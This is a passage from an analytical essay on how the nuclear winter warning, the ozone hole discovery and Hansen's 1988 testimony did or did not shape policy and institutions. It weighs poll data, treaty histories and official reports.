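The effect of Sagan's warning is hard to isolate because three weeks later, on 20 November, the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the area around Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million people watched it. The film showed no nuclear winter, but Sagan told viewers in the panel discussion that followed that the reality would be far worse. Newspapers then ran articles comparing the film with his theory.

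Americans were also already afraid of nuclear war. The freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, had drawn about a million people to a march in New York in June 1982. By the autumn of 1983 the movement was past its peak, and a freeze resolution had just failed in the Senate.

Powell compiled answers to 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 about whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. On average, about 40 per cent of respondents thought so in 1982, 39 per cent in 1983 and 22.5 per cent in 1991. The average peaked in 1982, before the launch, though the one-point difference from 1983 is too small to be meaningful. The averages are rough because they combine questions about the next few years with questions about whether war would ever come. The 1986 figure of 12.5 per cent comes from a single survey and averages a question about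 war with the Soviet Union and another about war with China. The long decline is still probably real.

These questions were also a poor test of Sagan's influence. He was arguing that a nuclear war would be worse than people thought, not that it was more likely. Someone who believed him might even have concluded that leaders would now be more careful. A better question asked people whether they would want to survive an all-out nuclear war. The share who said no rose from 53 per cent in March 1982 to 63 per cent in November 1985. Either the nuclear winter warning or the film could have caused this rise, and the poll does not show which.

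In another series of polls, the share of Americans who said they personally worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51 per cent in June 1983, 59 per cent in late September and 60 per cent in early December. Nearly all the increase came before the public had heard of nuclear winter, so a more likely cause is that a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. Powell suggests that the public had reached saturation point.

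There may have been a short-lived effect. In a survey dated 8 December, 18 per cent of Americans named a concern related to nuclear war as the country's top priority, twice the average for the year. But 52 per cent named the economy, and the survey came less than three weeks after the film. Overall, nuclear winter seems to have received a lot of publicity without making many more people afraid of nuclear war.

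### The scientific dispute

Other scientists soon found weaknesses in the model. It was one-dimensional, meaning it calculated how conditions changed with height but treated the whole hemisphere as one average column of air. It therefore had no coastlines and could not show how the enormous amount of heat in the oceans would warm nearby land. It also spread all the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start, whereas real smoke would begin in patches and let some sunlight through the gaps.

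The physicist Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb, doubted that smoke in the lower atmosphere could last for weeks or months. He pointed out that the atmosphere holds about 10,000 times as much water as there would be smoke from the baseline war, and that rain and evaporation recycle that water in about a week. Another physicist, S. Fred Singer, challenged the scenario in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 1984. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, wrote the next month that nuclear winter was "not yet established" and that talk of its consequences should wait until scientists understood the assumptions better.

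The amount of smoke was at least as uncertain. Weinberger cited a Pentagon-funded analysis of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. It found over 30 times less smoke from wildfires in July than TTAPS had assumed, and almost 300 times less in January. The discrepancy was serious, but it concerned forests and fields, and cities mattered most in the model.

One of the weaker objections came from Maccabee, who pointed out that the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora put about 200 million tons of particles into the stratosphere but cooled the northern hemisphere by less than one degree. However, volcanic dust mostly scatters sunlight, while soot absorbs it, so equal weights of the two need not have equal effects.

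The TTAPS scientists had acknowledged in their paper that the oceans would reduce the cooling, and they agreed that the problem needed better models. Results from the first three-dimensional models were mixed. They suggested that rain might remove much of the smoke, but also that the sun would heat the rest and make it rise, keeping it in the air longer. They also showed that widespread cooling was more likely after a war in summer than in winter.

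Sagan also replied with an argument about the burden of proof. He accepted in *Parade* that he and his colleagues might have missed something that would make the effects milder. But he wrote that scientists had repeatedly underestimated nuclear weapons, and that with billions of lives at stake, assuming the better outcome was not obviously the cautious choice. This is a good argument for taking an uncertain danger seriously, but it does not justify presenting the danger as settled, as some of the campaign's statements did. Ehrlich, for example, told the conference that there was "simply no question" that the long-term effects of any nuclear war would be catastrophic.

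In 1986, also in *Foreign Affairs*, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published a milder estimate. They expected something closer to a "nuclear fall", or autumn, which would vary a lot from place to place. It might still cause major crop failures, especially after a war in spring, but it would probably not wipe out humanity. Powell quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who judged that by then nuclear winter already had a permanent place in the popular political imagination.

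The revision weakened the claim about extinction much more than the claim about famine, because crops can fail at temperatures well above minus 23 degrees. Later research has revived the idea in a different form. In 2010, Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock argued in *Scientific American* that even a regional nuclear war could cause suffering around the world.

### Reports and research money

Several official responses followed the surge, but the most important studies had begun before it. The US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, held a first meeting on the effects of dust and smoke in April 1982. The Pentagon agreed to pay for a full study in early 1983, months before the *Parade* article. A three-year international study by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) finished in September 1985, so it must have started about a year before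 the launch. These dates favour the preparation view. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes most of what followed.

| Response | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Academy study | First meeting April 1982; Pentagon funding early 1983 | December 1984: severe effects plausible, but their size unknown |
| SCOPE study | About 1982 | September 1985: indirect effects of a large war could do more harm worldwide than direct ones |
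| US government research | Fiscal year 1983 | $3.5 million in 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986 |
| Pentagon report on policy | Congress demanded it in 1984 | March 1985: no change of policy |
| Joint research programme of US agencies | White House science adviser requested a plan in February 1984 | Began October 1985, with no fixed duration |

The Academy studied a war of 6,500 megatons and found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern hemisphere, but said it couldn't confidently quantify them. When Sagan treated this as an endorsement, Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the Academy's panel, wrote to the *New York Times* to complain about "partisans claiming that it is settled". GAO wrote that the Academy found summer temperatures on land could fall by 50 to 77 degrees Fahrenheit. This looks like a conversion error. Temperatures of 10 and 25 degrees Celsius are equal to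 50 and 77 degrees Fahrenheit, but a fall of 10 to 25 degrees Celsius is a fall of 18 to 45 degrees Fahrenheit.

Research spending grew after the launch. The Pentagon's share rose from $400,000 in the 1983 fiscal year to $2.5 million in 1986. But the officials who planned the joint programme had offered the White House options of up to $14 million for 1986, and it chose $5.5 million, all from the agencies' existing budgets. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, supplied $5 million of this. Some of the scientists who drafted the plan wanted a full-time manager, but the programme got a coordinating committee that had no control over the money.

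This programme was the closest the United States came to creating a new institution in response to the nuclear winter warning. The United Nations published its own study in 1988, but no government or international organisation set up a permanent body to keep reviewing the subject.

The Pentagon's report shows why accepting the science changed so little. Weinberger agreed that severe cooling was possible and concluded that existing policies "remain fundamentally sound", since nuclear winter was one more reason to deter war. He also presented it as a reason to continue the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defences. Congress was dissatisfied and ordered a second report. Sagan told a House hearing that he would have given a student a D, or perhaps a C minus, for the first one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*.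 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, replied that he had not heard a word of science from Sagan. He also rejected Sagan's proposal for joint research with Soviet scientists, saying that the Soviets let politics taint their findings.

Nearly everyone involved found that nuclear winter supported what they already wanted. Sagan wanted deep cuts and thought a freeze a good first step, while the Pentagon wanted newer weapons and missile defence. Maccabee, who considered nuclear winter improbable, argued that the possibility made civil defence more necessary. These were ready-made solutions of the kind Kingdon described. The officials in charge of American nuclear weapons, however, saw no reason to change policy. An official working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff told GAO that there was no new guidance on nuclear winter, and that planners assessing targets still considered only immediate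 blast damage.

### Nuclear winter and the arms treaties

The strongest claim for the campaign is that it helped end the arms race. Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The theory also gave opponents of the arms race a scientific argument that officials had to answer in public, and it reached audiences in both the Soviet Union and the West. Even so, historians have largely dismissed nuclear winter as a political movement.

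Evidence from the time mostly supports the doubters. In March 1986, GAO found little to indicate that nuclear winter had helped bring the superpowers back to arms talks. The main idea of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was to eliminate them altogether, which the United States had been proposing since 1981. The total explosive power of the American stockpile had already fallen by nearly three-quarters in about twenty years, as the military replaced large, inaccurate bombs with smaller, more accurate ones.

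The treaty also fell short of what the theory seemed to require. If TTAPS was right about the 100-megaton war, the superpowers needed to give up almost all their nuclear weapons, but the treaty left them with many times 100 megatons. The theory may still have made Gorbachev more willing to accept a deal already on offer. That would be a real contribution, but a much smaller one than the theory's admirers claim, and little besides his own recollection supports it.

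ABC's film *The Day After* complicates Reagan's case, because it may well have been the picture of nuclear war that moved him in the autumn of 1983, if any did. He wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Powell also repeats a story that Reagan later sent the director a telegram crediting the film with a part in the missile negotiations, but this is second-hand and the diary is better evidence.

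### A scientific panel, four decades later

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, including those on climate and agriculture, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries voted in favour, including China, while Britain, France and Russia voted against.

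The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* named 21 members in July 2025. One of them, Georgiy Stenchikov, had worked on the Soviet models of nuclear winter in the early 1980s. The panel first met that September and is due to report in 2027. In the speech *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's head of disarmament, said the panel was created because the risk of nuclear war was growing and the last UN study was old. The UN was responding to general fear of war, without a new discovery or a campaign on the scale of 1983. The panel has been asked to write only one report, so it is not yet a standing assessment body.

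The US National Academies published a new study in 2025. Toon, now one of the longest-serving researchers in the field, was still explaining the uncertainties in a public lecture at Stanford in October 2026. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of the lecture, gives estimates of deaths from a nuclear war that range from none to the whole population of the Earth. It says scientists still have to work out the likely targets, the fuel in them, how fires start, how much smoke they produce, how high the smoke rises and how much of it the rain removes. Most of these were already on the Academy's list of uncertainties in 1984.

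## The ozone hole, 1985: did the discovery produce the treaty?

Sagan's critics could point out that nobody had measured a nuclear winter, but British scientists had measured the ozone hole from the ground, using a record almost thirty years long. Governments were already negotiating when the news broke. They signed the Montreal Protocol little more than two years after the scientists published, which makes this look like the plainest case of a surge of attention producing an institution, but the chief American negotiator later played down the hole's part in the treaty.

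### How CFCs destroy ozone

For decades CFCs seemed close to perfect because they don't burn, poison people or corrode metal, and they were cheap to make. By the late 1980s about 30 per cent of production went into refrigerators, freezers and air conditioners, a quarter into spray cans and another quarter into foam, according to UNEP. Most of the rest was used for cleaning, including cleaning electronic circuits.

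Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) reach the ozone layer intact because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down and rain doesn't wash them out. Strong ultraviolet light then splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls one of the three oxygen atoms off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. Further reactions release the chlorine, which can then destroy more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy over 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

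Scientists worked this out almost by accident. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust, found that chlorine could set off such a chain reaction, but they knew of very little chlorine at that height. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as the source. They realised that CFCs would carry chlorine to that height and that some kinds would last for more than a century, as Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, told a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005).

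### The spray-can bans

Molina and Rowland took their finding to the press. They warned that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a boycott of spray cans that used CFCs. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes a vicious response. Manufacturers paid for full-page advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were working for the KGB.

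The boycott worked anyway. SC Johnson, which made household sprays, broke with the rest of the industry and advertised its products as safe for the ozone layer, and other companies followed. Almost every American company had switched away from CFCs by 1978, when US agencies banned them from non-essential sprays. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also banned them, but most of Europe kept using them.

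At this point nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Several countries had changed their laws on the basis of a hypothesis and a cancer estimate, which counts against the idea that people act only once a danger is visible. But this was a very easy case. The alternative propellants cost so much less that Mexico's spray-can industry switched on its own initiative. Refrigerators and foam had no such cheap substitute, and the bans did not cover them, much as Downs would have expected.

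International work went more slowly. UNEP had a research plan by 1977, and in 1981 its members decided to draft a treaty. Estimates of future ozone loss kept changing, which helped anyone who wanted to wait. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and sharing information but required no cuts. It named CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect the ozone layer.

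### The discovery at Halley Bay

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977, aged 24, and inherited a backlog of handwritten ozone readings. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, an account from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, he first compared old and new readings for an open day. He expected them to match, which would have reassured visitors that Concorde and spray cans were doing no harm, but they didn't.

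He worked through the rest of the backlog and found that spring ozone over the Halley Bay station had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Benedick gives a larger fall, of about 40 per cent since the 1960s. The figures probably differ because they are based on different months and years.

Hardly anyone had expected to find the damage over Antarctica. Scientists thought CFCs would first deplete ozone at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little to lose, and would reduce the total by only about 1 per cent a decade. They had overlooked the effect of the Antarctic winter, when the air high above the continent cools below minus 78 degrees Celsius and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine from CFCs into a form that destroys ozone quickly once the sun returns in spring.

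Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin blamed CFCs in their paper, and Farman confidently repeated this to reporters. Andersen and colleagues point out that he had no proof in 1985.

### Whether NASA threw the readings away

According to a popular story, American satellites had detected the hole for years, but NASA's computers discarded the low readings as errors. Benedick repeated the story to the Senate, and it now appears in textbooks. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give a different account from inside NASA.

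The story has some basis. NASA's software calculated ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (A hundred units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level.) The software flagged readings far outside that range as unreliable, including a great many Antarctic readings from September and October 1983.

But the staff, who were running about nine months late, processed the October 1983 data in June 1984 and spotted the problem within hours. Once they had ruled out a faulty instrument, they looked for ground measurements to compare. The American station at the South Pole had reported normal values, about twice as high as the satellite's. Those values were wrong, and the scientists responsible later withdrew them, but NASA had no way of knowing that. Halley Bay's readings weren't in the international archive. New data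 from the South Pole confirmed the satellite results in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following summer.

Shanklin had already written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether its satellites could confirm his low values, but his letter went to a centre in Virginia that didn't handle the satellite data. Japanese scientists also reported low ozone at a conference in 1984, but few people took notice.

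Pawan Bhartia presented the satellite results in 1985, so he has a reputation to defend. But a summary from December 1984 shows that NASA knew of the low readings five months before the British paper appeared. The popular story is right about the software, but wrong that NASA's scientists missed the low readings.

In August 1985 the team showed a map of the hole, which covered all of Antarctica. Rowland got hold of a copy and passed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November. Newspapers and magazines around the world then printed many more images of the hole. The surge in public attention may therefore have started closer to November than to May. Rumours spread that the extra ultraviolet light had blinded sheep. In 1986, 79 environmental groups in Europe and America called for an end to CFCs within ten years, and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging.

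### From Vienna to London

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs from non-essential spray cans |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, with no cuts |
| 16 May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the British Antarctic Survey's paper |
| 7 November 1985 | The *New York Times* prints the satellite map |
| Late 1986 | Negotiations on the Montreal Protocol begin |
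| 16 September 1987 | 24 countries and the European Commission sign the Protocol |
| March 1988 | An international panel concludes that CFCs are to blame |
| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to phase out CFCs and set up the Multilateral Fund |

The Montreal Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the CFCs by 1999. Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years, and the treaty banned trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join.

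Governments signed the treaty six months before the panel settled what was causing the ozone hole. While negotiators in Montreal were finishing the text, a scientific expedition was flying through the hole in a converted spy plane. Its first results came out about two weeks after the signing.

### Why the producers changed sides

In 1972, before anyone had accused it of doing harm, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, invited other manufacturers to study the gases' possible effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies later funded at least $20 million of research. The industry nevertheless fought restrictions for more than a decade. Refrigeration and air-conditioning companies denied the science and said that substitutes were dangerous or didn't exist. European spray-can makers told their governments the same thing, although they were selling CFC-free cans in the United States.

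Producers and governments were especially close in Europe. Benedick recalls that company executives sat on official delegations and that an instruction from the European Community came on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

The American side moved first. In 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits, and in 1988, after the panel's report, it said it would stop making CFCs. The evidence had become stronger, but DuPont's commercial position had changed too. American companies had already given up CFCs in spray cans and faced the prospect of further laws at home, so a treaty would at least bind their competitors. DuPont was also working on substitutes. In 1987 a team of experts advising the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that these would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Even at the top of that range, a kilogram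 would have cost less than $9, little compared with the price of a refrigerator. By then both the science and its own interests gave DuPont reason to support limits, so its conduct is weak evidence for the influence of either.

Robert Reinstein, an American trade official, negotiated the treaty's article on controls. In an oral history from ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, he says that the British company ICI didn't have substitutes yet, and that the talks became something close to a trade negotiation. The Americans wanted to limit each country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports), while the Europeans wanted to limit only production. The Europeans exported about 40 per cent of what they made, so they could have met a production limit by cutting exports while still supplying their own factories and customers.

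Over dinner and beer, Reinstein and a European colleague decided that the solution was to control both. Neither had permission to suggest this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it. Each then called the idea interesting and promised to take it home.

### Whether the hole shaped the first treaty

Reinstein's story could suggest that the ozone hole had little to do with the deal, and Benedick comes close to saying so. He told the Senate that during the negotiations most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, because it didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had found no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. In his view the treaty was based on theories about the future and was not a response to damage. Bhartia and McPeters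 also say the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though they are sure it helped people accept the cuts.

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* also offers an explanation of the treaty that doesn't depend on the hole. Haas drew on more than 35 interviews, along with files from UNEP and the US State Department, and concluded that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials did much to bring the treaty about. They gathered the evidence, brought it to governments and companies, and in some cases took over decision-making channels. Winning over the US government and DuPont mattered most, because that changed the choices facing everyone else. The network was active before the discovery. In 1984 about 150 scientists from various countries began a joint review of the ozone layer that eventually ran to nearly 1,100 pages.

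Reinstein remembers it differently, and calls the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". UKRI goes further, saying that the British research "led directly" to the treaty. IISD says the discovery spurred governments on, but its brief wrongly lists the American spray-can ban among the measures that followed the discovery. The ban came seven years earlier.

Benedick and Reinstein may both be right, because Benedick was describing what scientists would accept as evidence and Reinstein was describing what was on people's minds. A picture of the hole could alarm a minister while the ministry's scientists left the hole out of their calculations. Benedick and UKRI also each have a reason to emphasise one part of the story. Benedick was presenting the treaty as a model of acting before there is proof, and UKRI funds the organisation that found the hole.

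A better test is to compare the treaty with what governments were discussing before the discovery. The terms changed a great deal, though the date hardly did, since the Vienna resolution had already named 1987. In early 1985 the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries mainly wanted other countries to copy their limits on spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on CFC production capacity. Neither side was proposing to halve CFC consumption across all uses.

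The hole is an obvious candidate to explain the change between 1985 and 1987, but there are others. In those years the big scientific review came out, DuPont changed its position, and Congress began considering bills of its own. When Senator John Chafee asked Benedick in May 1987 whether his bills had helped the negotiations, Benedick said they had. Public alarm about the hole could have influenced Congress, though, so the bills aren't an entirely separate explanation.

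The treaty also doesn't look like an attempt to close the hole. Chlorine in the stratosphere had reached about three parts per billion and was still rising. Scientists later worked out that Antarctic ozone would recover only if chlorine fell back to two parts per billion, and that holding chlorine steady would make the hole permanent. Halving the use of CFCs was far from enough for ozone to recover. It seems most likely that the hole made it easier to win support for deep cuts, and perhaps kept the talks from slipping past 1987, while the size of the cuts came from models that did not include the hole and from bargaining over trade.

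### The estimate of five to ten years

A much stronger claim, that the treaty would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery, comes from Deloitte's *A report on the economic and social impact of selected NERC-funded research* (2015). The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds the British Antarctic Survey, commissioned the report.

To estimate how long the treaty would have been delayed, Deloitte asked the British Antarctic Survey how long the hole might have gone unnoticed if the Survey hadn't found it. The answer, which allowed for the Japanese station and the American satellites, was five to ten years. Deloitte then assumed the treaty would have been delayed by the same amount, rather than studying the negotiations to work this out.

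Both steps are weak. NASA had already submitted its own results in December 1984, and it showed its map in August 1985, three months after the British paper. The map might have had less impact without Farman's long record beside it, and the NASA team never published its conference paper. But Rowland saw the results that month and knew how to use them. Without the British paper, a delay of months seems far more plausible than one of five years. On the second step, negotiators already had a framework treaty and a target date, and if Benedick is right about the anomaly, they could have reached some agreement without any hole.

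Another problem with the money figures is that they probably overstate what the discovery was worth. NERC's *Ozone hole* (2023), a two-page summary, says that the research saved Britain about £1.3 billion a year, or £6.1 billion to £11.2 billion in total, and prevented almost 300 skin cancer deaths a year. Deloitte calculated the benefit for a single year and added it up over five years for the low total and ten for the high one, discounting later years. It could find no study of a delayed treaty, so it used estimates for a world with no treaty, which would have been much worse off than a world that acted in 1995.

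Deloitte called its figures indicative and said it hadn't validated the evidence it was given. NERC's summary omits these warnings, and UKRI repeats the five-to-ten-year figure as Deloitte's finding without mentioning that it came from the discoverers' own organisation.

### The tightening after 1987

The case that the hole led to what happened next is far stronger. Scientists had gone to Antarctica to study it with aircraft, balloons and new instruments, and their results went into the Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988. The panel found that CFCs and halons were responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone had declined by small but significant amounts over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. The models behind the Montreal Protocol had predicted neither the hole nor this decline, so they were probably underestimating future losses as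 well.

Governments moved quickly after that. The European Community, which had led the opposition, decided in March 1989 to ban CFCs. In London in June 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out and added more chemicals. They also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Early in the talks an Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." By 1990 India's environment minister was among those leading the push for the fund.

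The ozone losses over the northern hemisphere may have frightened these governments more than the hole did, because their own voters lived under them. But the hole had prompted much of the research that established the theory as fact, so after 1987 it influenced governments at least as much through evidence as through headlines.

The treaty also made later changes easier. In 1988 UNEP's director set up expert panels, whose members included people from industry, to advise on what to control and how fast. By 2016 governments had amended the treaty five times and sped up its timetable six times, and the list of controlled chemicals had grown from eight to more than 90. Specialists prompted much of the later tightening. Papers by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders and his colleagues led to a faster phase-out of one group of substitutes in 2007 and to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut back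 another group because they warm the climate. An institution that gains powers this way fits the preparation view better than the fading view. The fund is also still running, and in July 2026 delegates were considering how much money it would need for 2027 to 2029, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

Giving up the chemicals was easier than the industry had warned. By 2017 the parties had phased out 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controlled. Only about 15 per cent of the old uses had switched to other fluorinated chemicals. The rest had switched to different technologies, been eliminated by stopping leaks, or disappeared. Most people never had to give up anything they would miss, so Downs's third stage hardly occurred.

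### The ozone layer now

UNEP and the WMO publish a full scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The most recent complete one, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

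The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence about recovery because it depends so much on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept a wide area cold enough for ozone loss. It adds that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

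Leaks of industrial chemicals and debris from spacecraft could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The treaty's limits don't cover these chemicals, which factories use up as raw material for other products, and more of them are escaping into the air than scientists expected.

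## Hansen's testimony, 1988: the witness, the heat and the plans already made

Nine months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, James Hansen told the US Senate that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. He spoke during a severe heat wave and drought, which may have done more than he did to put the subject on front pages. American officials had been discussing an international climate panel since 1986, although many people date the politics of climate change from his testimony.

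### What Hansen told the senators

Hansen gave three conclusions. The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time since temperature measurements began. He could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". In his computer simulations, the effect was already strong enough to make events such as summer heat waves more likely.

Hansen's famous "99 percent" applied only to whether the warming was real, not to what had caused it. He explained the calculation in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs (Hansen, 2021). The world's average temperature in any one year typically differs from its thirty-year average by about 0.13 degrees Celsius. By 1988 it had risen by 0.4 degrees, three times as much, and he put the odds of a random fluctuation that large at under 1 per cent. He relied on other evidence to identify the cause. The warming was about as fast as his models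 predicted from the extra greenhouse gases, and the upper atmosphere was cooling while the surface warmed. Carbon dioxide has this effect, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

Hansen's calculation compared the warming with the climate's year-to-year variation, but the climate can also drift for decades. At a hearing in November 1987, a Commerce Department official had noted that the planet cooled from about 1940 to 1970. If natural causes could do that, they might also produce a long warming, and Hansen's figure did not rule this out. Hansen turned out to be right, but many climate scientists thought at the time that he had gone further than the evidence. When an official at a NASA meeting on the morning of his testimony said that no respectable scientist would claim to have detected human-made warming, Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to.

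He was more careful about the drought. Reporters who wrote that he had blamed it on the greenhouse effect were wrong, though he had given them some encouragement. By his definition, a third of summers between 1951 and 1980 counted as hot. He estimated that the chance of a hot summer had since risen to between 40 and 60 per cent, which did not explain any particular summer. But he also suggested a reason why the Midwest and Southeast might be especially prone to extreme heat. He now calls this a mistake, because his model represented the oceans too crudely to support it.

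### Three attempts to get noticed

Hansen and his allies planned for publicity. Hansen told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that the November hearing, which Wirth had chaired, might have been more effective in hot weather, and Wirth scheduled the next one for June. The day before the June hearing, Hansen phoned Rafe Pomerance, an environmental campaigner, because he wanted good media coverage. Wirth moved Hansen to the top of the witness list in case the television crews left early. Hansen had also written a line for the press, but he forgot to use it until a *New York Times* reporter questioned him after the hearing. He said it was time to "stop waffling so much", and the newspaper quoted the line in its front-page story the next morning.

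Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, compared Hansen's 1988 testimony with his two earlier ones and concluded that he had learned to speak to non-scientists. In June 1986 Hansen explained at length how climate models worked and what they couldn't do, and Senator John Chafee had to interrupt to ask what the green on a map meant. In November 1987, on a rainy day, Hansen again spent much of his time on methods, and officials from NASA and the Commerce Department stressed the uncertainties. In 1988 he put his conclusions first and mentioned the need for better models in a single sentence at the end. Besel found one article on the 1986 testimony in the *Washington Post* and none in the *New York Times*. Neither newspaper covered the 1987 testimony.

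Besel accepts that the weather helped, but comparing the three hearings can't show how much, because Hansen improved his speech in the same year that the drought came. The 1986 hearing was also in June, so summer alone was not enough. Two earlier newspaper stories add a little evidence. In 1981 one of Hansen's papers put the greenhouse effect on the front page of the *New York Times* for the first time, according to the American Institute of Physics, but no surge of attention followed. In March 1988 the *Times* reported on an inside page that the 1980s were the hottest years on record, which became one of Hansen's main points in June. Hansen could evidently make the front page without the summer of 1988, but the story didn't spread until then.

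It is harder to say whether the drought would have produced a surge of attention without Hansen. Reporters were already speculating about its causes, and they would have found plenty of scientists to quote at a climate conference that opened in Toronto four days after his testimony. But more reporters came to the conference than expected, and his testimony may have drawn them.

### A receptive audience

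The sociologist Sheldon Ungar (1992) argued in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* that scientists' warnings about global warming drew little notice until the drought created a "social scare". He built on Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that problems compete for limited attention, adding that audiences are more willing to listen at some times than at others. In his view, environmental claims do best when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events", and people become less receptive as their concern about the event fades.

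The order of events and the failure of the two earlier hearings both fit his argument. But this was one summer in one country, and the heat, the testimony and the Toronto conference all came within a few weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. Concern was also growing before the drought. Polls in a National Academies Press book show that 12 per cent of Americans thought global warming a very serious problem in 1982, after the pollster had explained it to them, and 24 per cent did in 1986. In Germany, far from the American drought, a group of physicists warned of a "climate catastrophe" in 1986, and attention rose steadily through 1988 into the early 1990s.

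Ungar's argument therefore explains the sudden jump in American news coverage better than it explains the longer rise in concern. Coverage dropped once the weather returned to normal, as he would expect, but stayed well above its level in the early 1980s.

### The plans for a panel

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Scientists meet at Villach, Austria, and agree that serious warming is likely |
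| July 1986 | Three international organisations set up a six-member advisory group |
| May–June 1987 | WMO's governing bodies ask for an intergovernmental assessment |
| 25 March 1988 | WMO invites governments to join an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" |
| **23 June 1988** | **Hansen testifies** |
| 27–30 June 1988 | The Toronto conference calls for cuts in emissions |
| November 1988 | The IPCC holds its first session |
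| 1990 | The IPCC publishes its first report; the US Global Change Research Act becomes law |
| June 1992 | Governments sign the UN climate convention in Rio de Janeiro |

The scientists at Villach concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring the largest rise in temperature in human history. They came mostly from developed countries and spoke only for themselves. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP wanted a climate treaty at once and wrote to urge the US secretary of state, George Shultz, to act.

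Agrawala traces the IPCC to a dispute that Tolba's letter set off within the US government. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the science first. The Department of Energy objected that government officials hadn't prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. An assessment body whose members were governments answered the Department of Energy's objection, let the White House put off a decision, and let supporters of a treaty start bringing other countries in.

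The 1986 advisory group could have done the job in principle, but it had no budget and no duty to report to governments. WMO and the Americans also reportedly wanted to stop Tolba from controlling climate policy as he had controlled ozone policy.

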